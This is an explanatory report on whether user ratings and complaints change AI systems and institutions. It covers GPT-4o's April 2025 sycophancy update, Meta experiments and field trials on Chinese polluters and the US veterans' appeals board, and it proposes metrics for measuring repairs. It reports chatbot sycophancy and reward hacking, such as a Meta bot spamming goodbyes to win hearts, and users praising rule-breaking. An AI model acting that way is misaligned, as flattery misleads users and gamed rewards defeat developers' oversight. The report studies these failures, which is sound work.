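According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, OpenAI may train on conversations with the consumer versions of ChatGPT unless the user opts out. But if a user who has opted out rates an answer, "the entire conversation associated with that feedback may be used" for training. A version of the policy on OpenAI's main website, dated 13 March 2026, leaves out this exception. By default, OpenAI does not train on business customers' data.

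According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company unlinks the whole conversation around a rated answer from the user's ID, stores it for up to five years, and may train on it. Google also collects the last 24 hours of chats when people who have turned off the setting that saves their activity submit feedback, according to a set of answers from August 2026 published with its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. Trained staff review this material, and Google can use it to improve its machine learning and keep it for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account.

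These policies describe what the companies may do with a rating, but a user cannot learn from them whether a particular rating reached a reward model or how much weight the company gave it. Separating ratings from accounts protects users' privacy but makes it harder for a company to tell someone what happened to their feedback.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and made it sycophantic, so that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that it also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

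OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

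OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Offline test results generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response. The A/B test was unlikely to catch the sycophancy because thumbs-up ratings were among the things OpenAI measured in such tests, and a model that has learned to win those ratings by flattering people should score well on them.

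OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. Users posted examples of the flattery on social media, and by Sunday the company had concluded that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

By OpenAI's account, user ratings helped change how the model answered everyone, for the worse. The size of their effect is unknown, because OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish a comparison with a version trained without the ratings. In an earlier, shorter report, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". People rate an answer by how it seems at the time. Someone who quits a job on a flattering chatbot's advice may not regret it for months, and is unlikely to go back and press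 thumbs-down.

Complaints led to the model's correction mostly through channels other than training. Public complaints could reach people with the authority to withdraw the update, whereas a thumbs-down given that weekend could, as training data, only have influenced a later version. Ratings may also have helped to alert those people, since OpenAI was monitoring user feedback at the time, but someone still had to interpret that feedback and decide to act.

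OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block releases over problems with a model's behaviour even when A/B test results look good. It also said it would give long-term satisfaction much more weight when using feedback.

### The withdrawal and return of GPT-4o

Users had a different complaint in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Some had grown attached to the older model, which had a reputation for pleasing people, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Paying customers protested, and OpenAI reversed its decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. The protest almost certainly caused the reversal, because OpenAI cites users' feedback and had no other obvious reason to restore a model it had just removed.

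On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, about six months after bringing it back. It said it had brought the model back partly because some subscribers needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to something else. Business and education customers could use GPT-4o inside custom chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026), a post on a small trade blog, gives 14 January 2027 as the date when software developers will lose access.

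OpenAI justified the retirement by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. But it had restored the model only for paying subscribers, so if the 0.1% is a share of all users, that total includes many people who could not have chosen GPT-4o. The 0.1% could also be several hundred thousand people, since ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users as early as April 2025.

The Keep4o campaign was still active in October 2026, according to the Chinese technology publication 量子位 (*下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续*, 2026). One supporter proposed that OpenAI release the weights of the retired GPT-4o so that the company would no longer have to run it. Users protested again the next month, when OpenAI set a retirement date for a newer model (Blake, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*, 2026).

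The protest of August 2025 delayed one retirement but did not stop OpenAI from retiring models that some people want to keep, although the company gave two weeks' notice the second time. It is also debatable whether OpenAI should have given way, because users had complained in April that GPT-4o was too agreeable, and some of those who wanted it back in August liked it for much the same reason.

### Live tests at Meta

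The GPT-4o update changed several things at once, but Han and colleagues varied only the weight on predicted hearts. They trained three versions of a chatbot, one with no weight, one with a moderate weight and one with a high weight. They then randomly assigned Meta AI users to one of the three, and recorded at least a million prompts for each version.

| | No weight | Moderate weight | High weight |
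|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts per million answers, approximately | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Training on hearts raised the share of answers that received a heart by 9.7% with the moderate weight and 28% with the high weight. Because the team assigned users at random, this is good evidence that the feedback changed the chatbot's behaviour. However, the team calculated the p-value of 0.034 for the 9.7% rise as if each prompt were independent, when one enthusiastic user can give many hearts. Allowing for this would weaken the evidence for that rise, which might no longer be statistically significant. The 28% rise is much less likely to be due to chance.

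The chatbot became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but its answers stayed about the same length. It also started saying goodbye too often. Users tended to give hearts at the end of conversations, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The reward model learned this pattern, and the chatbot learned to exploit it. The high-weight version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn when a user typed gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version that was not.

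Reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose, makes the 28% rise hard to interpret, because some of the extra hearts may have come from the farewells and not from better answers. The high weight added about 280 hearts per million answers, while the average helpfulness score fell by 16%. That score is only a model's prediction of what trained annotators would prefer, but the drop suggests that many users who never gave a heart got worse answers.

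Another team at Meta later decided against training its chatbots directly on ratings. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of a model that plays fictional characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They found four problems with models that predict a thumbs-up:

- Users often skip a clarifying question and rate the final answer, so the models prefer long answers to questions.
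- Users often give a thumbs-up as a conversation ends, when flattery and good wishes are common.
- Some kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play, have a different ratio of positive to negative ratings from others. A model can therefore predict ratings by recognising the kind of conversation, without judging the answer.
- The models pay too much attention to how satisfied the user already seemed earlier in the conversation.

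The team still used predicted thumbs-ups to help select example answers for training. Seven of the eight versions it released to the public increased engagement in week-long A/B tests. Those tests compared whole new models, trained mainly on the preferences of paid annotators, so the gains do not measure the effect of users' ratings.

*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method that a smaller company, Slingshot AI, tested on Ash, its mental health chatbot. The method used what people did next, such as expressing agreement, complaining or coming back another day, instead of ratings. In simulated conversations, rewarding the chatbot only for getting users to agree with it produced 95% of the improvement in predicted return visits that came from rewarding a broad mix of signals.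 But the simulated users also wrote shorter messages, which the researchers took as a sign that they were disclosing less.

The version trained on the broad mix increased return visits in a live A/B test. The researchers argue that people have to come back before the chatbot can help them, but they did not measure whether users' symptoms improved.

### How much a model can learn from noisy feedback

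A rating is noisy if it does not reliably reflect the quality of the answer. Collecting more ratings does not necessarily help, because a company generally cannot estimate the noise from the ratings alone, as *CleanRM* (2026) explains. Suppose users like 60% of a chatbot's answers. Perhaps 60% of the answers are good and users like all of those, or perhaps 80% are good and users like only three quarters of them. The company would see the same ratings either way, so it also needs some answers whose quality it has checked separately. *CleanRM* uses a small set of these.

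People also give feedback in words, by correcting the chatbot or asking again. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 109 conversations and found such feedback, most of it negative, in more than half of the users' later messages. They then used the content of complaints to write better answers and trained a model on those answers. The training improved results on a test of short questions but not on one with longer, more complex questions.

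Praise can be a particularly misleading training signal. Liu, Zhang and Choi found that some users praised a chatbot for breaking its safety rules, to encourage it to go further. A company that rewarded every praised answer would also reward the ones that broke the rules.

A newer study, *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026), found more benefit in user feedback. Two models revised faulty answers, once with the user's feedback and once without it. In 1,000 examples from real conversations, the larger model fixed the problem 89% of the time with feedback and 70% without. The smaller model fixed it 53% of the time with feedback and 26% without. The researchers argue that earlier studies missed this benefit because they used language models as judges. When only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, the judge preferred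 it in 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. A company that relied on such a judge could discard useful feedback.

The test somewhat favours feedback, because a revision counted as a fix if it did what the user had asked, and only one of the two models' attempts had access to that request. Human reviewers also agreed only weakly with the automated assessments of real conversations. Agreement was much better on a second set of examples, in which the researchers had planted the mistakes, and feedback helped there too.

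Revising one answer is also easier than improving a model for everyone. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a language model to pick out feedback that should apply to anyone asking the same question, and only 47.9% of the feedback did. In one example, a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. That feedback is useful in that conversation, but a chatbot that learned from it to make all pasta vegan would serve most people worse.

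*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports gains from training on real conversations, including in reasoning. But its experiments used a fixed set of conversations and did not test what happens when a deployed model keeps learning from its users. The farewells at Meta and the flattery at OpenAI suggest that small biases could build up in such a system.

### Tracing a single rating

A person who presses thumbs-down can't check its effect the way someone who appeals a moderation decision can see whether the platform reverses it, and even the company would struggle to find that effect. In Meta's experiment, a single heart was one of a million examples for the reward model, whose scores were one of three influences on the chatbot. To measure that heart's effect, the team would have had to retrain the chatbot without it and compare the two versions. Training usually involves random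 choices, so the versions would probably differ more by chance than because of the missing heart.

The effect of one ordinary rating can almost never be measured, although Han and colleagues showed that the causal effect of all the ratings together can be. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which a single user's votes could leave a lasting change in a model's behaviour. Companies therefore have a security reason to limit any one person's influence, but doing so also makes the effect of honest complaints harder to trace.

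### Why raters do not represent users

Chatbot ratings come from users who choose to give them, whereas OpenAI selected the participants in its survey on the Model Spec. At Meta, heart ratings came disproportionately from certain kinds of conversation, including emotional bonding with the chatbot, recommendations and personal writing.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a chatbot sends a million messages, 100,000 of them in companionship chats and the other 900,000 in answer to practical questions. Users give a heart to 0.55% of the companionship messages and 0.05% of the practical answers:

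| | Messages | Hearts | Share of all hearts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companionship | 100,000 | 550 | 55% |
| Practical questions | 900,000 | 450 | 45% |

Overall, 0.1% of messages receive a heart, as at Meta, but a tenth of the messages receive more than half of the hearts. A reward model trained on them would learn mostly what people like in a companion, and the company might then use it to train the chatbot that answers tax questions. In Meta's live test, hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

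The company could correct the imbalance by giving more weight to each heart from a practical conversation. Nie and colleagues similarly adjust their sample of training conversations to match the overall mix of use or a chosen target. But this weighting does not correct for differences between people who rate and people who don't within each group. If the people who rate tax answers are mainly those pleased to hear they owed nothing, giving their ratings more weight will not show whether the answers were right.

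## Field experiments that assign complaints at random

Outsiders can choose at random which problems to complain about, even though they can't retrain a company's chatbot to see what its users' ratings changed. Researchers have tried this with polluting factories in China. In a related American study, an agency's own lawyers criticised randomly chosen decisions about veterans' benefits. Both studies compare what happened after the criticism with a fair estimate of what would have happened without it, though neither involves AI.

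### Complaints about Chinese polluters

China's largest industrial polluters must have instruments that record the pollutants in their smoke or waste water every hour. The readings go to the local environmental regulator and to public websites. Even so, more than 33% of these firms broke an emission limit in 2019.

Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues (2024), in *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?*, randomly divided all 24,620 monitored firms into three groups. From May to December 2020, volunteers complained about violations by firms in two of the groups and did nothing about those in the control group. For one group, they complained privately by messaging the regulator, using a government website or hotline, or phoning the firm. For the other, they complained publicly on Weibo, a Chinese social media platform similar to Twitter, and tagged the regulator. The public and private complaints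 had much the same wording.

Graduate students checked the readings for false alarms, such as instrument faults, without knowing which group each firm was in. They accepted 5,366 of the 12,596 apparent violations as real. The volunteers filed 2,941 complaints, at most one a week about any firm.

| | Share of firms | Violations, compared with control group | Sulphur dioxide in smoke | Organic pollution in waste water |
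|---|---|---|---|---|
| No complaint | 1/7 | – | – | – |
| Private complaint | 5/7 | −24% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Public complaint | 1/7 | −62% | −12.2% | −3.7% |

Control firms broke a limit on about nine days in every 1,000. The estimates imply about seven such days for the private group and fewer than four for the public group. The waste water result is less certain than the others because it just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Nearly all the reduction in violations came from firms that had broken the limits in the seven weeks before the experiment.

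The regulators already had the pollution readings, so they learned from the complaints only that somebody minded. The experiment therefore measures the effect of pressure, whereas a complaint about an AI system often supplies information too. The history society, for example, would be telling the platform something its classifier had missed.

Other citizens filed 5,478 complaints about the monitored firms during the same months, so the results show the effect of extra complaints, not of having a complaint channel.

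Compliance was also fairly easy. When Buntaine and colleagues joined inspectors on a few visits, they found that almost all the large firms already owned the equipment they needed but sometimes switched it off to save energy. The measurements stopped when the complaints did, so it is unclear whether firms later switched the equipment off again.

### The effect of ten likes

To test publicity by itself, the researchers also paid a promotion company to add about ten likes and shares to a randomly chosen half of the Weibo posts. The other posts received an average of 0.66. Regulators replied to about 16% of the ordinary posts and 22% of the promoted ones. About 7% of the ordinary posts and almost 12% of the promoted ones led to a documented inspection or audit.

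Publicity seems to matter because it can affect regulators' careers. Officials told the researchers that local politicians wanted economic growth, which favoured lenient enforcement, but that a protest over pollution could end a career. A popular post is a sign that a protest is more likely. Regulators closer to the end of their five-year terms, when most promotions happen, responded more to public complaints. This comparison is only suggestive, because regulators' terms were not randomly assigned.

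Threatening in a private message to take the matter to a higher level of government made no significant difference. The public complaints did not lead other citizens to file more complaints. Buntaine and colleagues also found no increase in signs that firms had tampered with their instruments, such as missing hours or suspiciously low readings.

The promoted posts are good evidence that visibility makes officials respond, but the purchased likes were unrelated to how serious a violation was. The students had checked every violation they complained about, but a regulator that reacts to ten likes might react just as readily to a popular complaint that is wrong, as New Zealand's health service may have done when it dropped its surgery tool.

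### Whether regulators neglected other firms

An experiment like this can exaggerate the effect of complaints if the complaints only move attention from one firm to another. Suppose two firms each break the limits ten times a year. A complaint sends the only inspector to the first firm, and its violations fall to six. The second firm notices that nobody visits any more, and its violations rise to 14. Comparing the firms suggests that the complaint prevented eight violations, but the total is still 20.

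To test whether regulators were neglecting the control firms, Buntaine and colleagues varied the share of firms in an area that could attract complaints. They put 95% of firms in the complaint groups in a random 60% of China's prefectures, which are large administrative areas, and 70% of firms in the remaining prefectures. If regulators were neglecting the control firms, those firms should have done worse in the 95% areas, where regulators had more complaints to handle.

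The control firms' violations did not differ significantly between the two kinds of area. However, the margin of error was about 0.4 percentage points either way, compared with a normal rate of 0.9%, so this test alone could have missed a substantial shift. Air quality stations outside the firms' control measured about 3.5% less sulphur dioxide in the 95% areas, although this difference was only weakly significant. If complaints had simply moved pollution around, the air should have been no cleaner. Some displacement remains possible, but it probably did not cancel out the benefit.

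### Quality review at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

The US Board of Veterans' Appeals hears veterans' appeals of government decisions about their benefits, mostly disability benefits. Veterans who lose can appeal to a separate court, which may reverse the Board's decision or remand it (send it back for further work).

In 1998 the Board set up a programme to catch mistakes before it issued decisions. It selected drafts at random for a team of experienced staff lawyers to read. If they found a legal error, they wrote a memo to the judge, who could correct the draft. The feedback came from colleagues rather than veterans, so the programme tests whether expert criticism changes decisions.

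Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019), in *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*, used data on nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016, when the lawyers reviewed 5% to 10% of drafts. Random selection made the reviewed and unreviewed decisions comparable. The reviews had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often the court remanded decisions, and the estimates were too precise for a small sample to explain the result. The programme was therefore ceremonial by the definition used for complaint channels, at least for the decisions it reviewed.

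The comparison could have missed a benefit if the memos taught judges to write all their decisions better, because unreviewed decisions would have improved too, just as every user gets a retrained chatbot. There is little sign of this in later figures. *VA Disability Benefits* (Curda, 2023), testimony to Congress from its auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that the court wholly or partly remanded more than 80% of the cases appealed to it in fiscal years 2019 to 2022.

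### How the Board reported 94% accuracy

The Board also used the reviews to calculate an "accuracy rate", the share of drafts in which the lawyers found no error. For more than a decade it told Congress and the public that this rate was between 91% and 95%, according to *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research's summary of the study. Yet when veterans appealed decisions that the lawyers had found no errors in, the court remanded nearly three quarters of them.

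Veterans choose which decisions to appeal, so this does not mean that three quarters of the Board's decisions were faulty. In SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, two of the researchers report a fairer comparison, in which the review team found inadequate reasoning only one-sixth as often as the court did in the same decisions.

Ho and colleagues explain the failure by a conflict between the programme's two purposes. Each error the lawyers flagged gave a judge the chance to improve a decision, but it also lowered the accuracy rate. Suppose 600 of 1,000 drafts contain a flaw that the court would object to, and judges correct every flaw that the reviewers report:

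| | Reviewers who find a sixth of the flaws | Reviewers who find them all |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts corrected | 100 | 600 |
| Published accuracy rate | 90% | 40% |
| Flawed decisions sent to veterans | 500 | 0 |

The stricter team does far more for veterans, but its agency looks much worse.

In *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues conclude from the Board's internal records that the programme's failure was "likely by design". They argue that the Board used the programme to placate Congress with an appearance of accuracy. David Ames had run the review office, so he knew the programme unusually well but also had a personal stake in the argument. The random selection establishes that the reviews had no appreciable effect on the reviewed cases, while the claim about motive depends on how the researchers interpreted the records and their interviews with officials.

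Some of the leniency may have come from a reasonable change in how the Board counted errors. GAO's *Veterans' Benefits* (2002) criticised the Board for understating its accuracy. By 2005, according to GAO's *VA Disability Benefits*, the Board had stopped counting errors that could not lead to a reversal or remand. This change cannot explain why the reviewers missed so many errors that did lead to remands.

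About three quarters of the reasons for remand concerned poorly explained decisions. When GAO questioned the Board's officials for the 2023 testimony, they offered a different defence, that the law does not define an adequate explanation and so gives the court wide latitude. They have a point, since a remanded case can end in the same result with better reasons. But Curda also found that the Board did not check whether judges, who were free to ignore the memos, corrected the errors listed in them. Reviewers reported only errors they considered "undebatable", and the accuracy rate for cases under the newer appeals system was 91.9% in 2022. Officials said that reducing remands was not their goal, although it had been one of the programme's stated goals in the period that Ho and colleagues studied.

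### Publicity and incentives

Publicity is the best-supported explanation for why the Chinese complaints worked, because the researchers varied it at random. The Board's memos were internal, so a judge who ignored one faced no public criticism. But privacy cannot fully explain the difference, since private complaints in China still reduced violations by about a quarter. Those complaints went to regulators who could punish a firm, or to firms that such a regulator might inspect, whereas the Board's reviewers could only advise.

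Both studies had a measure of success that the organisation under criticism did not control: the emissions readings in China and the court's rulings in the United States. Such a measure was not enough unless a bad result also harmed the people who could prevent it. Chinese firms often broke the limits even though anyone could look up their readings, but regulators had reason to fear that a visible complaint would turn into a protest. The Board reported high accuracy while the court was remanding most of the cases it heard. It could point to its own accuracy rate when Congress asked about quality, and SIEPR notes that performance measures like this one affected its funding.

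The Board's judges were also under pressure to work quickly. Each had to decide 25 to 30 cases a week, and a typical case had thousands of pages of exhibits. One judge told the researchers, "I could have integrity here or I could stay employed." Rewriting a draft took time judges did not have, while many polluters only had to switch on equipment they already owned. This difference in effort may explain the different results as much as publicity does, and comparing two studies of such different institutions cannot separate the two explanations.

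An AI company could accidentally reproduce the Board's conflict by rewarding appeal reviewers for a low reversal rate. Reviewers could meet the target by rejecting valid appeals, and the engineers would never learn of the mistakes.

### Complaints about AI systems

A brief search, mostly of research on reporting hate speech, found no published experiment in which researchers randomly chose which faults in a deployed AI system to complain about and then measured whether the operator fixed them. The experiments with feedback buttons on YouTube and TikTok come closest, but they measured only what the platform next showed the account that complained.

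Studies that don't assign complaints at random leave open whether complaints change what platforms do. *A feast for trolls* (2021) describes a project whose participants reported about 1,250 toxic messages to social media platforms, which removed about 500 (40%). The removal rate fell from nearly 60% in the early months to 30% later, while the number of people using the project's reporting dashboard grew from 100 to about 1,000. The paper treats the decline as a sign that people need more media literacy, presumably because newer participants reported messages that broke no rule. The platforms may also have become less responsive.

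The project had no comparison group of similar messages that nobody reported, so it is unclear how many of the reported messages the platforms would have removed anyway. Leaving a random half of the messages unreported would have created such a group, but some were death threats, and it would be hard to justify ignoring those for an experiment.

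## Metrics that could show a causal effect

An operator could run such an experiment more easily than outsiders can, because it knows which complaints it upheld and when it changed its system. It would need a better metric than the reversal rate, which can stay the same whether or not the system improves. Five other metrics measure what happens to a fault after somebody complains about it. These metrics alone can't prove that the complaint caused the outcome, but an experiment can compare them between faults that engineers heard about and faults they didn't.

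### Recurrence and persistence

The recurrence rate is the share of upheld complaints whose fault still appears when someone tests the system again later:

**recurrence rate = upheld complaints whose fault still appears ÷ upheld complaints retested**

Calculating this metric requires a set of test cases for each complaint. For the history society's photograph, testers might run 20 other pictures of captured flags through the classifier three months after the appeal. Testing only the original photograph would reveal little, because the platform may have added it to a list of approved images. A chatbot also needs repeated tests, since it can answer the same question differently each time. If it misstates a refund policy in 10% of its answers, one retest has a 10% chance of catching the error, while 20 retests have about an 88% chance of catching it at least once.

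An operator could lower its recurrence rate without fixing anything, by choosing easy test cases or by upholding only complaints about faults that no longer occur. Independent testers can prevent this if they write the test cases themselves, keep some of them secret and review a random sample of rejected complaints. The Board of Veterans' Appeals had no such check when it reported accuracy above 90% based on its own reviewers' judgments.

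A repair can also pass its retest and then disappear when the company trains its next model. Persistence measures how many repairs last:

**persistence after k versions = repaired faults still absent k versions later ÷ repaired faults retested**

If each new version brings back 5% of the faults that had stayed repaired until then, only 74% of the repairs will survive six versions (0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74). To measure how many repairs survive, the operator has to keep its test cases and run them on every release, as software companies commonly do for ordinary bugs. The operator could cheat by training each new model on the stored cases, so that it passed those but still failed similar ones. Testers therefore need to write new variants from time to time.

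### Linked changes and the time they take

Engineers can enter complaint numbers in the record of each change they make. The operator can then calculate how many complaints led to one:

**linked share = upheld complaints linked to a recorded system change ÷ upheld complaints**

The linked share depends on whether the operator counts complaints or issues, where an issue is a group of complaints that the same repair should resolve. Suppose the operator upholds 1,000 complaints about 100 issues, and 600 of the complaints concern the same issue. If it repairs only that issue, the linked share is 60% by complaints but 1% by issues.

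An operator could most easily inflate the linked share by attaching every open complaint to the next routine model release. Someone other than the operator therefore has to verify the links, as with the Oversight Board's recommendations. An auditor could run the test cases with the change switched off. If the fault returns, the change fixed it, although engineers might have planned the change before anyone complained.

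The same records show how long a repair took:

**time to change = date of the first version that passes the retest − date of the first complaint**

An operator can look fast by leaving out the faults it never repaired. Suppose people complain about ten faults, and the operator repairs four of them after 10, 20, 30 and 40 days. The median time for the repaired faults is 25 days, but six of the ten faults remain. The share of all faults repaired within a fixed period, such as 90 days, also counts the unrepaired ones and would be 40% here. Repair times also look shorter if the operator starts the clock when it upholds a complaint, which leaves out the wait for a review, or stops it when an engineer writes the repair, which leaves out the wait for a release.

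### Sensitivity to merit

Independent reviewers first sort the complaints into valid and invalid ones, without knowing what the operator did. Sensitivity to merit then compares how often the requested change followed each kind:

**sensitivity to merit = share of valid complaints followed by the requested change ÷ share of invalid complaints followed by it**

The ratio of the share of valid complaints acted on to the share of invalid ones acted on can be misleading on its own. An operator that acts on 40% of valid complaints and 10% of invalid ones has a ratio of 4, while one that acts on 2% and 0.1% has a ratio of 20, although it ignores nearly all complaints. Publishing both percentages makes this difference visible.

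A feedback channel could score well even if engineers never read the complaints. They would still find some real faults through their own testing, and they would have little reason to change behaviour that was correct. If they would have made the requested change in 20% of the valid cases and 5% of the invalid ones anyway, the ratio of the two rates is four even though the complaints had no effect. Measuring what the complaints added requires randomly withholding some of them from the engineers.

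### Why users are the wrong unit

Withholding randomly chosen users' complaints would not show a causal effect if everyone uses the same model, because any fix would also reach the users whose complaints were withheld.

Companies face a related problem, called interference, in their own A/B tests. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) explains that each new version of a recommender is trained on data from users in both halves of the test. As a result, neither half gets the model that would exist if everyone had been in the same half.

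Measuring the resulting error is disruptive even for a company that controls the whole system. *BAFF* (2026) describes a test on an online advertising auction platform. The researchers gave a reference model all the traffic for two days to clear its training data of records that other models had produced. After another stage that generated mixed data, they split the traffic equally five ways and compared the results for three days. They kept these periods short to limit the risk to the business.

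A company could instead train two models, one with the complaints and one without, as Meta did with heart ratings. That measures the effect of all the complaints together, but training a second large model is expensive. It is cheaper to randomise the order in which engineers fix issues, which can be done even though every user gets the same model. For example, engineers could fix the handling of historical photographs now and the filter's mistakes with Slovak slang later.

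### A trial with 200 issues

Suppose an operator groups its upheld complaints into 200 distinct issues. It sends a random 100 to its engineers immediately and the other 100 three months later. Everyone who complained gets an individual correction right away, so the delay affects only changes to the system. Just before the operator sends the second group, testers who don't know which group each issue belongs to retest all 200.

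| | Sent at once | Delayed |
|---|---|---|
| Issues | 100 | 100 |
| Fault recurs | 60 | 80 |
| Fault gone | 40 | 20 |

**effect = 80% − 60% = 20 percentage points**

Twenty of the delayed faults went away although nobody had sent them to the engineers, so about half of the 40 repairs would probably have happened anyway. Without the delayed group, the operator could have claimed credit for all 40.

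Chance could account for some of the difference, because the coin tosses might have put more of the stubborn faults in one group. The standard error measures how much the estimate would typically vary for such reasons:

**standard error = √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 100 + 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.063, or 6.3 percentage points**

The 95% interval runs from roughly 8 to 32 points, about two standard errors either side of the estimate. Sending the issues to engineers therefore very probably helped, but the benefit could be modest or large. With the same percentages but only 20 issues in each group, the interval would run from about −8 to 48 points, which includes no effect. An operator would need about 1,100 issues in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 75%, and few are likely to have that many.

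The operator must count every issue in its original group, even if engineers ignored it. If it dropped the ignored issues from the group sent at once, that group would contain only issues engineers chose to work on, while the other group would still include ones they would have ignored.

The trial measures the effect of telling engineers about an upheld complaint three months sooner. It leaves out valid complaints that the operator rejected, and any influence complaints have through journalists or regulators. To measure sensitivity to merit, the operator would have to randomise complaints before its own staff judged them, and have independent reviewers decide which were valid.

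### Repairs that affect other issues

One repair can fix several faults. If engineers train a classifier to recognise historical photographs of flags, the classifier may also stop wrongly removing museum posters, a fault that could be among the delayed issues. Suppose repairs to the issues sent at once also fixed ten of the delayed faults. Without this spillover, 90 of the delayed faults would have recurred, and the estimated effect would have been 30 points instead of 20.

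Spillover can also exaggerate the effect. Engineers busy with the issues sent immediately may neglect faults they would otherwise have found, including some of the delayed ones. The study of Chinese polluters checked for this by varying the share of firms that could attract complaints in each area. An operator could similarly send engineers 90% of the issues immediately in some randomly chosen languages and 50% in others, then see whether the delayed issues did worse in the 90% languages.

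Another remedy is to group related issues into clusters and randomise whole clusters, though this makes the estimate less precise. If the 200 issues formed 50 clusters of four, and outcomes within a cluster were moderately similar (a correlation of 0.3), the standard error would rise from 6.3 points to about 8.7. The interval would run from roughly 3 to 37 points.

A generally better model released during the trial doesn't bias the comparison, but it can leave little effect to measure. If the new model removed 90% of faults by itself, the complaints could increase the share removed by at most ten percentage points.

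The operator also has to keep the delayed complaints out of its training data. If it automatically adds every reversed decision to the next training run, the model will learn from all 200 issues. The comparison would then measure only the engineers' contribution, and might show no effect even if the system learns well from complaints.

### Which repairs can wait

During a deliberate delay, people keep suffering from a fault the operator knows about. That may be acceptable for mislabelled holiday photographs, but not for a chatbot that encourages suicide or a benefits system that invents debts. Serious issues have to go to the engineers immediately and stay out of the trial. Some laws may also forbid a delay, such as the EU's new duty to correct reported misuse of image generators. Some faults will turn out worse than they looked, so someone outside the trial needs the power to end a delay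 early.

With these exclusions, the trial can't show how the operator handles the most serious complaints, which it may well fix faster than the rest.

Operators often don't need to delay issues deliberately, because engineers can't work on everything at once. If engineers can take up 50 issues a month, 200 issues will take four months in any order. The operator could send them the urgent issues first and the rest in random order. Each month, testers would compare the issues already sent to engineers with those still waiting. Medical researchers use a similar method, called a stepped-wedge trial, when they introduce a treatment in one place after another.

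Under this staggered method, the average wait is no longer than the backlog already requires, and a lottery may be fairer than starting with whoever complains loudest. The comparison must use issues tested in the same month, since the model may improve from one month to the next. The comparison ends when the last batch goes out, because no issues are left waiting.

With a fixed number of engineers, taking up one issue sooner means taking up another later. So although a staggered trial can show that sending an issue to engineers gets it repaired, it can't show whether the system has fewer faults overall than it would if the engineers had ignored complaints and worked from their own list.

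### Finding a pattern in individual reports

Both kinds of trial require someone to first group the complaints into issues, and some faults don't show up in any single complaint. For example, a person refused a loan usually can't tell whether the lender treats similar applicants the same way.

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) proposes a process in which people report problems with a particular AI system, an administrator combines the reports over time, and certain results lead to action. For example, a hospital might learn from staff reports that an AI note-taking tool makes mistakes about medicines that patients must take on a schedule, and tell the developer. As of June 2026, the researchers knew of no such public mechanism in mainstream use for AI. If an administrator published in advance which results would lead to which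 action, outsiders could see when it had failed to act.

An earlier paper supplies a statistical test. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, ask whether a group files more than its share of the reports. Its share depends on both how often the system harms its members and how readily they report:

**share of reports ÷ share of population = relative risk × relative reporting**

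Relative risk is how often members of the group suffer the harm, compared with the average for everyone. Relative reporting is how many reports they file for each actual harm, also compared with the average. Suppose a group makes up 10% of loan applicants but files 17.5% of the reports, a ratio of 1.75. If its members file at most 1.25 times the average number of reports per harm, their relative risk is at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4, meaning the system harms them at least 40% more often than average.

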